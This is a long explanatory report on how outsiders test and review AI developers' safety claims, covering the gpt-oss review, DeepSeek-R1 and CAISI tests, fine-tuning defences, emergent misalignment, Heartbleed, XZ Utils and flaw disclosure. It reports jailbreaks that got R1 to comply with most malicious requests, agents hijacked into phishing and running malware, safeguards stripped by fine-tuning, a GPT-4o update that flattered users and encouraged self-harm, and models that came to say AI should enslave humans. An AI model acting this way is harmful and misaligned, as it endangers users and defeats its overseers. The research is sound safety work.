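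Outsiders can't repeat that test with what OpenAI published. The company didn't release the altered copies. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's paper on the tests, reports that they used a near-final version of the model rather than the released one. OpenAI also assumed an attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing, so making new copies would be expensive. Some of the biology questions are also unpublished.

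OpenAI instead invited three outside parties to review its methods: METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and the researcher Daniel Kang. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for such experiments, so reviewing the methods was more productive than repeating the work.

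The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper, received unpublished details of the data and test set-up, and had a one-hour question session with the researchers. METR (2025) also read transcripts, but these came from o4-mini, an older OpenAI model on which the company had tried out the procedure. SecureBio also tested an altered gpt-oss on biology tasks and found it generally more capable than an unaltered DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, but less reliable than OpenAI's o3.

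OpenAI restricted what the reviewers could recommend. According to METR, proposals had to concern catastrophic risk, either improve the search for dangerous capabilities or add tests, and be feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

Together the reviewers made 22 recommendations and labelled 12 highly urgent. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones. METR made 17 of the 22, including six urgent ones. METR reports that OpenAI claimed to have adopted nine of those 17, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight.

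Some of the changes were substantial. One test asks models to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, and an early version had overestimated how well they did. OpenAI fixed the test and reran all the models. It also added a similar test built from procedures unavailable online, and began to report refusals separately from failures due to lack of knowledge. It rejected three urgent proposals and gave its reasons. For example, one reviewer wanted to drop the laboratory-procedure test from the criteria because it covers real-world risk imperfectly, and OpenAI replied that no other test provided the same warning signal.

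One of METR's urgent requests was for clear criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI answered that it makes the decision through a "holistic process", and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share those thresholds or the reasoning behind them. The model card gives reference scores for individual tests, such as the 36.4% that marks the top fifth of human experts on one test, but it doesn't explain how OpenAI combines the results into a verdict. So even someone with the altered copies, the questions and every transcript could not check whether OpenAI was right to conclude that gpt-oss stayed below "High".

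METR's account of the review also needed OpenAI's approval. METR says it didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison between the criteria for "High" in the published paper and those in an earlier draft, because the company treats drafts as confidential.

The review evidently improved the tests, and OpenAI disclosed more about it than companies usually do. It still wasn't community review, because OpenAI chose the reviewers, set the scope and could veto what METR published. Anyone can test the released weights. But failed attempts to make a dangerous version would support OpenAI's claim only weakly, because outside researchers would probably have far less computing power and expertise than the attacker OpenAI assumed.

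### Twelve violations in 500 trials

Even for a simpler claim, an outsider's test can look more decisive than it is. Suppose a developer says that its assistant gives a violating answer to 1% of harmful requests. A researcher sends it 500 harmful requests and finds 12 violations, a rate of 2.4%. If the claim were true, the researcher should expect about five. The probability of 12 or more is

P(X ≥ 12) = Σ C(500, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99⁵⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.005,

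where the sum runs from k = 12 to k = 500 and C(500, k) is the number of ways to pick k trials out of 500. An assistant with a true rate of 1% would do this badly in about one test out of 200, which looks like strong evidence against the developer.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, which may not be true. Suppose the researcher sent 50 different requests ten times each, and the assistant always fails on 1% of requests and never on the others. Each request it fails on produces ten violations, so two such requests among the 50 are enough to exceed 12 violations. The probability of drawing at least two is about 9%, so the result would no longer be very surprising. Real models fall somewhere between this case and full independence, since they fail on some requests only some of the time.

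The formula also assumes that the researcher measured the same thing as the developer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that published comparisons of failure rates often violate this assumption. They liken this to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. Adding patients would not fix that trial, just as adding test runs does not fix a comparison between mismatched AI tests.

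In this example, the mismatch could be in the system prompt. If the developer tested the finished product, whose system prompt lists what to refuse, and the researcher tested the bare model through a programming interface, they tested different systems. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* therefore recommends that testers report the system prompt and any safety settings.

The developer and the researcher may also have counted differently. Perhaps the developer tried each request once, while the researcher tried each of the 500 requests three times and recorded a violation if any of the three answers was harmful. If an assistant violates in 1% of independent tries, the chance of at least one violation in three tries is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. The researcher should then expect about 15 violations in 500 requests, so a result of 12 would be slightly better than the developer's claim implies.

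Temperature is harder to correct for, because its effect on the violation rate isn't predictable. Larsen ran every request at four temperatures, with five random seeds (the numbers that start off the random choices) at each. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received different verdicts in different runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share that varied between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Yet across the four models, full compliance was least common at the highest temperature, perhaps because the answers had become less coherent. All four models were small, so the results may not apply to the largest ones.

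A different grader could explain the whole gap. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight language models grade the same 900 answers by the same written rules. The answers came from an open model under attack by prompts meant to get round its safeguards. One grader counted 1.0% of the answers as harmful compliance and another counted 24.8%. Three of the smaller graders caused most of the spread, because they tended to label harmful answers as merely evasive. Without those three, the highest count was still twice the lowest, and on three other sets of answers the ratio was between 1.7 and 2.8. The developer's 1% and the researcher's 2.4% differ by a factor of 2.4. (The rates in Bin Safi's experiment were much higher than 1%, so the comparison is rough.)

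A developer can't rule this problem out by showing that its grader usually agrees with a better one. On another of Bin Safi's sets, a grader found no violations in 900 answers but still agreed with the reference grader 78% of the time, because most of the answers were plain refusals that both graders recognised.

With the developer's items, system prompt, settings, counting rule and grader, the researcher could take the 0.005 rate more or less at face value. If the researcher doesn't have them, the developer can reply that the researcher tested something else, and may be right. The 12 answers would still be worth publishing, because if they are harmful, the developer has something to fix whatever the true rate is.

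### Should test items be public?

The researcher would have the developer's test items if the developer had published them. Developers and testing organisations disagree about whether to publish test items, because published items can end up in models' training data. This can happen without the developer intending it, since training data often come from the open web. A model trained on a safety test may learn to refuse those particular requests but remain just as willing to answer similar ones, which raises its score without making its users safer.

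The case for publishing tests is that they contain mistakes, which outsiders can find only if they can read the items. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez et al., 2021) examined four public test sets for stereotyping in language systems. Each item was a pair of nearly identical sentences that were supposed to differ only in, say, the social group they mentioned. Some pairs differed in other ways too or contained grammatical errors, and it was often unclear what the tests were meant to measure. These flaws could have led developers who relied on the scores to the wrong conclusion about their systems. The paper could identify the flaws because all the items were public.

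SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 programming problems, offers evidence both for and against open evaluation. It isn't a safety test as such, but OpenAI used it in the August 2025 gpt-oss model card to help assess whether the models could speed up AI research. The card credits the set with fixing "incorrect grading of correct solutions" in an earlier version. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. As The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 82 of them (59.4%), or about a sixth of the whole set, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, because publication had let the answers leak. The faulty checks were public too, but finding them still took a deliberate audit.

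Keeping a test private does not prevent mistakes either. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics questions from the research institute Epoch AI, which keeps most of them private so that models can't train on them. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. Outsiders could not have found most of those errors because they could not see the questions. The figures don't show that private tests are worse than public ones, since OpenAI audited only problems that models tended to fail. But until the update, people who cited FrontierMath scores had to trust Epoch that the problems were sound.

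MLCommons, an industry consortium, tries to get the benefits of both openness and secrecy with AILuminate, a benchmark that tests how chatbots respond to hazardous requests. It has 12,000 practice prompts and another 12,000 hidden prompts for official grading. If a developer has trained its model on the practice prompts, the model should do noticeably better on those than on the hidden ones. Outsiders can look for flaws in the practice prompts they can see and assume that the hidden ones have similar flaws, but they can't confirm that or rerun the official test. A company's official grade therefore depends on how carefully MLCommons checks the hidden prompts. MLCommons could publish them after it stops using them for grading, but outsiders would then find any mistakes only after companies had advertised their grades.

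## Where has community review confirmed or corrected safety claims in open AI projects?

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, anyone could download the weights and test them. But DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation of R1, as Bowen and colleagues noted that July, so outsiders had no safety figures to check and began by producing their own.

### The first tests of DeepSeek-R1

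Before the end of January, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, used an automated testing tool they had built to compare a version of DeepSeek-R1 with a beta version of OpenAI's o3-mini. They judged 12% of the DeepSeek model's responses unsafe, against 1.2% of o3-mini's. They called the assessment preliminary. They tested only the "70b version", a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's outputs, so the 12% figure does not describe R1 itself.

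On 31 January, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a much worse result for R1 (Fortune, 2025). It blocked none of the 50 harmful prompts they sent it. Fifty prompts is a small sample, but if R1 blocked even one such prompt in ten, the chance of it blocking none of the 50 would be only about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). The prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection, so other people could repeat the test.

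*Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested the safety of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models in Chinese, which its authors believed nobody had done before for R1. They also list tests by the companies Adversa AI and Chatterbox Labs that found serious weaknesses. Companies that sell AI security services have a commercial reason to publicise failures, but university groups reached similar conclusions, which makes the findings more credible.

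DeepSeek built R1 and V3 from the same base model, and its openness allowed researchers to look for the cause of differences in their safety. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3. The training that made R1 better at reasoning may also have weakened its safeguards, but the two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

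Some closed models shared R1's weaknesses. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) found that people could easily remove R1's safeguards by modifying it. They found the same for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, closed models that customers could fine-tune (train further on their own examples).

These results range from 12% to 100%. The testers used different versions of the model and different requests, and some added tricks to get round the safeguards, so the figures should not be averaged. In every test, though, R1 often gave harmful answers.

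### What peer review added

R1 also went through scientific peer review. *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on 17 September 2025, about eight months after the release, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes R1 as probably the first major language model to undergo the process. Peer review is less open than testing the weights, which anyone can do, because a journal's editors choose the referees. But DeepSeek didn't choose them, and two later discussed the paper publicly.

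In response to referees, DeepSeek added details about the model's safety and the kinds of data it was trained on, and toned down descriptions that made the model sound human. The published paper included the safety evaluation that had been missing in January. According to tech360.tv, DeepSeek reported that R1 and V3 scored slightly above average on six standard safety benchmarks, in a comparison that included OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, on DeepSeek's own set of 1,120 test questions, R1 was "relatively unsafe" without its external "risk control" safeguard.

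That second result matters to anyone who downloads R1, because the weights don't include the external safeguard. A company that runs R1 on its own servers has to build a replacement or run the model without one. DeepSeek's own tests confirmed roughly what outsiders had been reporting since January. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) summarises the paper as a warning that open-source systems are particularly vulnerable to malicious attacks.

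In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* (Springer Nature Research Communities), a critic called DeepSeek's safety evaluation very thorough but objected that all of it was static. A fixed list of questions can't show what happens when a malicious user keeps changing their approach until something works. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, one of the referees, told Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that, with fixed tests of reasoning, a model may have memorised the answers from the internet. He still thought that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand" by submitting to review, since others could now check and improve its methods.

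The referees also pressed DeepSeek on whether it had trained R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied it, but acknowledged that the base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained AI-generated text. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, another referee, said he couldn't be completely sure, but he found the denial plausible because other laboratories had tried DeepSeek's training recipe and their results suggested that it worked well enough without copied examples. The denial isn't a safety claim, but the case shows that outsiders can use a published method to support a developer's claim indirectly, without seeing the training data.

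DeepSeek has still described little of its training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* scores the company's disclosures, with one point per question. DeepSeek earned four points on the first 15 questions, which cover how it obtained and processed its training data. The report also mentions that somebody asked on the public issue tracker for an earlier DeepSeek model what the company's web crawler was called, and got no reply.

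### The US government's test

Thirteen days after the *Nature* paper, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published its own results. It had compared R1, an updated version called R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with four American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique (phrasing requests to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. On average, AI agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

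CAISI had a stake in the outcome. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary saying that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Some of CAISI's benchmarks are private, so outsiders can't rerun them. But its jailbreak result is consistent with the earlier university tests, and anyone can download R1-0528 and try a similar experiment.

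The comparison with American models is harder to interpret. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using the developers' online services. DeepSeek's weights are public, but those of GPT-5 and Opus 4 are secret. If CAISI tested those two through their developers' services, extra filters may have protected them, which could account for part of the gap between 94% and 8%. DeepSeek's figure is still the relevant one for someone choosing a model to run on their own server, because it describes what they would get without adding filters.

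### Whether users became safer

It is unclear whether this testing made R1 safer. DeepSeek released an updated version, R1-0528, in May 2025, four months after the first outside tests. CAISI calls it the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it evaluated, which suggests some improvement over the original R1. But R1-0528 still complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, so any improvement was small, and it isn't known whether DeepSeek changed anything because of the outside tests.

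Even a good fix would have reached only the people who installed it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025. Outsiders found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could correct the fault for everybody at once because it ran the model itself, as a closed service. Open weights make it easier for outsiders to find faults, but nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model from other people's computers.

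### Later Chinese models

Outsiders can confirm a developer's figure and still reject its conclusion, as CAISI did with a capability claim about a later DeepSeek model, V4 Pro. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) ran the open weights on cloud-based chips in April 2026 and first reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. This made a faulty set-up an unlikely explanation for any later disagreement.

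CAISI then ran tests it had chosen before seeing the results. On these, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. The model did well on widely used public tests, scoring 90% on GPQA-Diamond and 74% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, it scored 44%, against 60% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Developers may tune their models to the public tests, or the tests may measure different skills, but readers can't examine PortBench to find out.

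A developer could choose its safety benchmarks in the same way, so an outsider who only reran those tests would confirm the numbers without noticing the problem.

CAISI has also tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with mixed results. The model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models and helped with developing cyberattacks, but it appeared harder to jailbreak or hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI added that people who run such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, no matter how well the model resists jailbreaks.

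### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Some researchers have tried to remove that limitation by building safeguards that persist through retraining. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2024) described its method as the first to remain robust under the team's own rigorous attacks. That December, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-tested defences of this kind, using code the defences' developers had released. They concluded that the usual evaluations can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are.

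Casper and colleagues report that papers introducing defences against harmful fine-tuning often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other people test these defences, even the best last only several hundred training steps. Casper and colleagues add that defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

The two figures use different units, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. A model usually learns from a batch of examples in each training step. With 16 examples per batch, 500 steps amount to 8,000 examples, within the range claimed in the defence papers. Even confirmed resistance to thousands of steps might not stop an attacker, because Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

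The 2026 paper is somewhat credible as a settlement of the dispute because people from both sides wrote it. Casper's co-authors include Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the 2024 defence, and Peter Henderson, who co-wrote the December re-test. The argument has continued over newer defences. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) concludes that simple attacks can defeat such defences.

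Filtering dangerous subjects out of the training data may give longer-lasting protection, because it leaves less knowledge for an attacker to bring back. Casper and colleagues cite work in which filtered models withstood thousands of steps of retraining. That figure comes from the researchers who proposed the method, one of whom, Kyle O'Brien, is also a co-author of the 2026 paper. That paper gives several hundred steps as the best result in anyone else's tests, so the higher figure still needs outside confirmation. O'Brien's own experiments also showed that a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a document containing the answer.

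### Emergent misalignment

Outside researchers have also confirmed safety findings. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on one narrow task can make it behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to programming, the models then sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model.

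The result surprised many researchers. Four months later, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues found the effect in models from three open families, the smallest with half a billion parameters. They also produced it with other training material, such as bad medical advice. So the effect does not depend on one company's model or on computer code, although how often it appears varies with the model and the data.

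Small open models made this kind of check practical, since a model with half a billion parameters runs on an ordinary laptop. The finding also means that a developer's claim about an open model's refusal rate, measured before release, may no longer hold after a user fine-tunes the model, even if the fine-tuning was unrelated to the requests the developer tested.

### How many releases give reviewers anything to check

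Nobody can calculate a success rate for community review from these cases, because the reviewed models are not typical. According to Scientific American, R1 had been downloaded 10.9 million times by September 2025, more than any other open-weight model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. François and colleagues put the number of generative AI repositories on that site at 1.57 million in November 2024. Most will never be tested by a team from Cisco or a US government institute. Reviewers also have little reason to write up their results when they test an obscure model and find that its safety claim is true.

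Suppose 1,000 models each have a safety claim, and 100 of the claims are false. Reviewers examine the 20 models that look most suspicious and refute 15 of the claims. Someone who reads only the published reviews would think that 75% of safety claims are false, when the real share is 10%. They might also think that reviewers are good at catching false claims, although 85 of the 100 false claims remain unrefuted.

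No full count is available of how many open-weight releases report any safety evaluation, but Bowen and colleagues looked at three prominent open-weight models. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1, and Alibaba gave only basic results for Qwen-2.5. Meta said it had tested whether Llama 3.1 could help with weapons of mass destruction, but published only a vague sentence about the outcome. The closed models in the comparison, OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, were better documented, but only o1 came with results from both before and after the developer added safeguards.

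*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that leading open-weight developers ran rigorous safety evaluations, though they may have run some privately.

In a narrower count, Casper and colleagues searched the documentation of ten language models for safeguards specific to open weights. The models were the most popular 2025 releases from each of the ten organisations whose models were downloaded most from Hugging Face. Six of the ten organisations mentioned choosing or filtering training data for safety, sometimes in a single sentence. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what happens when somebody tampers with the model. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may use a safeguard without mentioning it. The count also leaves out ordinary safety tests, so R1 is marked "no mention"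 in every category despite the evaluation in its *Nature* paper.

Users of the other nine models therefore have no figure from the developers for how well the safeguards work after tampering. Outsiders can measure this, as they did for R1, but they would have no developer's claim to confirm or correct.

The main cases compare as follows:

| Claim | What outsiders could use | What they found | What followed |
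|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek made no safety claim for R1 in January 2025 | The weights | Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania: R1 blocked none of 50 harmful prompts, 11 days after release | DeepSeek published a safety evaluation after eight months |
| R1 scores slightly above average on standard safety benchmarks (September 2025) | The weights and the *Nature* paper | NIST: the updated R1-0528 responded to 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, 13 days after the paper | It is unclear whether DeepSeek changed its models as a result |
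| DeepSeek V4 Pro matches American models released two months earlier (a capability claim) | The weights and DeepSeek's reported scores | CAISI: one score reproduced, but overall performance similar to a model eight months old | CAISI published its results on 1 May 2026, after testing in April |
| A safeguard survives retraining (August 2024) | The defence's code | Qi and colleagues: evaluations can easily overstate durability, four months later | Researchers from both sides co-wrote a more cautious assessment in March 2026 |
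| Narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour (February 2025) | The published method and open models | Turner, Soligo and colleagues: confirmed in three model families, four months later | Researchers could study the effect on much smaller models |

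## Why does public material go unreviewed, and why do findings go unanswered?

Outside testers examined DeepSeek-R1 within days because it was famous. Most public material gets far less attention, yet supporters of open source have long argued that publication attracts scrutiny almost by itself. Their slogan, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", comes from *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999) by the programmer Eric Raymond. He called it Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system.

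In a more careful version, Raymond said that with enough testers and co-developers, people will quickly pin down almost every problem and somebody will find the fix obvious. Meneely's 2011 doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, quotes this version in full. It is most plausible for problems people run into while using the program, such as crashes, which they report because their work was interrupted. Somebody has to go looking for security flaws, because they usually don't interrupt anyone's work until an attacker exploits them.

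In 2009 Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams tested Linus's law on Red Hat's version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They used the change logs to count how many developers had worked on each file, then checked which files had known vulnerabilities, or flaws an attacker can exploit. According to the abstract in the Rochester Institute of Technology's *Publications* list, files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times more likely to have a vulnerability than the others.

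Meneely's thesis gives the shares behind this ratio, using a later and larger set of vulnerability reports. Developers changed 10,454 files over 16 months, and 284 of these (about 3%) had a known vulnerability. Among files with nine or more developers, 44% had one. But few files had that many developers, and those files made up only 9.5% of the vulnerable ones. In a 2010 replication that added the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark, files with six or more developers were at least four times more likely to be vulnerable in all three projects.

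These results don't show that extra reviewers do harm. The studies counted people who changed a file, and every change can introduce a flaw. Developers had also changed the vulnerable Linux files about 14 times on average, compared with four for the rest. The data include only flaws that somebody found, so heavily edited files may look worse partly because more people examined them. One result favoured Raymond's view. Files were more likely to be vulnerable when otherwise separate groups of developers had worked on them, perhaps because the groups had not shared what they knew.

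A 2014 study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, came closer to testing the law because it counted reviewers. Meneely and other colleagues analysed 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities found after release. According to the RIT list's summary, files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the analysis accounted for file size. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously helped review fixes for vulnerabilities. Perhaps Chromium's developers asked more people to review risky files, which would explain the first result. They would presumably have sent those files to experienced reviewers too, which makes the link between experience and fewer missed flaws more telling.

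*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's view that open source improves security only if people study the code and developers promptly fix the problems those people find. The paper also cites a worry that those who benefit from open-source software have no matching incentive to work on it.

### Heartbleed and XZ Utils

OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts the traffic of a large share of the world's websites. At the end of 2011 its developers accepted a new feature called a heartbeat, in which one computer sends a short message along with its length, and the other sends the message back. The code did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or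 encryption keys.

A second developer reviewed the change that introduced the Heartbleed bug into OpenSSL and missed the error. It stayed in the public code for 27 months before a Google engineer and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found it, and they made it public in April 2014. The mistake was not especially subtle, but the head of OpenSSL's foundation later wrote that the project had only one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Companies worldwide relied on the library, and each could assume that somebody else was reading the code.

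The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024 was deliberate. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found in most versions of Linux, and for years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes. Other accounts, which many researchers suspect belonged to the same operation, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control. Tan became a maintainer, and in February 2024 published a release with a backdoor that would let the holder of a secret key run commands on some servers through SSH, the standard program for remote login.

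Tan had hidden the malicious code in the public repository, inside compressed files that looked like test data. The script that inserted it into the finished program was only in the release archive, the package that Linux distributors download and build from. Someone could have read all the source code in the repository without seeing how the attack worked.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the XZ backdoor because SSH logins on his test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ's code and published his findings on 29 March 2024, 34 days after the backdoored version was released. By then the backdoor was in test versions of Debian and Fedora, two major Linux distributions, but not in their stable versions. The attacker was one of the people responsible for reviewing changes to XZ, whereas Heartbleed was a bug that one more competent reviewer might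 have caught.

Defenders of open source reply that openness also made this discovery possible, and they have a point. Freund could trace the delay, compare the release archive with the repository and publish what he saw without anyone's permission, and strangers took the backdoor apart within days. If the program had been closed, he could only have complained to its vendor about a half-second delay. But the public code helped him only after the delay had made him suspicious. Until then, nobody had noticed a problem in the public code, and Freund later wrote that the discovery had taken a lot of coincidences.

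### What is different about AI models

Anyone with a laptop can build and test OpenSSL, but DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A tester needs at least nine chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the model. Tan and colleagues argue that this requirement breaks open source's assumption that contributors can take part with ordinary hardware. Researchers can rent the hardware for a short test, but many will settle for a smaller related model, as one of the first teams to test R1 did.

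Tan and colleagues add that testing and monitoring a model for harm take sustained investment, which volunteers and underfunded organisations can't reliably provide. What people learn from using an open model also stays scattered. If a hospital and a bank run the same model and both see it fail, neither has a routine way to learn of the other's experience.

Expertise is scarce too, since a reviewer often has to understand both the subject, such as chemistry, and how to test models. Ordinary software projects have a milder version of this problem. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, said in *Nödrop*, an article in the Swedish magazine Elektroniktidningen, that his security team is hard to expand because the work needs an unusual set of very advanced skills.

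Reviewers with the right skills and hardware still have to choose among more than a million public repositories, and they understandably choose the famous models.

A reviewer and a developer may disagree about whether the reviewer has found a fault at all. Nobody argued that Heartbleed was intended behaviour. But suppose a reviewer finds that an open model helps with 2% of requests for forged documents. If the developer never stated an acceptable rate and said only that the model "resists misuse", it can answer that no model is perfect and close the report.

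Hall and colleagues recommend a practice from security engineering, in which designers write down which attacks a system should withstand and which it should not be expected to withstand. Ideally, anyone who thinks of a new attack could check this document to see whether the system's guarantees cover it. Hall and colleagues find that AI researchers have made more progress on stating what a system guarantees than on stating what it doesn't. Without a list of exclusions, a developer can see a finding first and then decide that it is out of scope.

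### Reporting a flaw

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually has somewhere to report it. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developer privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes the finding. Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd handle the reports, and many companies pay bug bounties for valid ones.

People who report flaws in AI models have much less protection and reward than people who report conventional software faults, according to *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025), a talk on behalf of a group from academia, security, industry and civil society. Google alone paid researchers $12 million in a year for finding conventional faults. An AI company's usual protections and rewards cover faults of that kind, such as a way to break into its servers, but mostly don't cover a model that produces deepfakes or gives harmful advice. OpenAI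 and Anthropic had begun to offer some bounties for these flaws. People who find one tend to email a single company, post it on social media before somebody else does, or keep it to themselves because they don't know where to report it.

None of these works well when the same flaw affects several products. For example, one jailbreak may work on models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but emailing one company leaves the other three unaware. Longpre proposed a standard form with the details a company needs to reproduce and rank a flaw, and a shared system that would pass each report to everyone who could help fix it. Recipients might include the supplier of poisoned training data, or companies that build products on someone else's model. As of April 2025, the group had worked out what the form should contain but had not built the system.

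Researchers also take a legal risk. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), by Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, summarises a review of seven leading generative AI developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Leading companies' terms of service prohibited many safety tests, such as jailbreaking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to look for national-security threats, so researchers who ran them risked losing their accounts or being sued. Several of these companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

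The brief proposes a "safe harbour", a commitment by companies not to punish researchers who test their systems in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for one in an open letter in March 2024. Companies might object that any attacker can claim to be a researcher. Computer security had the same difficulty, and Hall and colleagues recall that developers used to be openly hostile to people who reported flaws. Shared rules about disclosure made it easier to tell research from attacks, though that took decades and disputes still happen.

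The safe harbour does not seem to have become standard practice by 2026. In a paper from that year, Tan and colleagues still list terms of service among the things that can limit independent testing. Companies that give auditors access may also monitor what they do and can withdraw the access. Some of the seven developers may have improved their policies since the Stanford review.

These protections matter most for models that run on a company's servers. People who download open weights don't need an account, so the developer can't lock them out. Their problem is with coordinated disclosure, which includes a waiting period so that the developer can prepare a fix. The developer of an open-weight model can use that time to improve its next version, and businesses that run the model can add a filter if somebody warns them, but nobody can repair the copies on other people's computers.

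Old copies are a problem for ordinary software too. OpenSSL released a fix for Heartbleed on the day the flaw became public, yet almost three years later the search engine Shodan still found nearly 200,000 vulnerable machines online. Updating a fine-tuned model is harder than updating a library, because the user must repeat the fine-tuning on the new version and test the result again.

### Who may accept a change

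A finding changes the official version only if someone with the authority to change it agrees. In an open-source project, this authority is called merge rights. Anyone can propose a correction to a filter's code, for instance, but only people with merge rights can add it to the project.

If only one company can merge changes into a project, it can ignore a correct finding without giving a reason. The licence may allow outsiders to make a "fork", their own copy of the project with the correction. That protects people who switch to the fork, but customers of the company's product still get the uncorrected version.

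Even a willing developer can't just accept a proposed correction to model weights. A reviewer can fix a missing length check in code by editing a line or two, but can't stop a model from giving bad medical advice in Swahili by editing a few weights. The reviewer can contribute examples of the failure and new tests, but the developer then has to retrain the model and check that retraining hasn't damaged anything else.

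BigCode, an open research collaboration led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, tried to share control of its work. It released the StarCoder models for writing code, and *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) documents how it made decisions. Anyone in the community could join a working group and take part in its decisions. If participants could not agree, the question went to the head of the working group and, as a last resort, to a steering committee. Programmers could also ask the project to remove their code from its training data.

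An outsider with a safety concern therefore knew whom to persuade and where to appeal, which most open-weight releases don't make clear. The steering committee still made the final decision, and the project depended on the two companies for much of its funding and computing.

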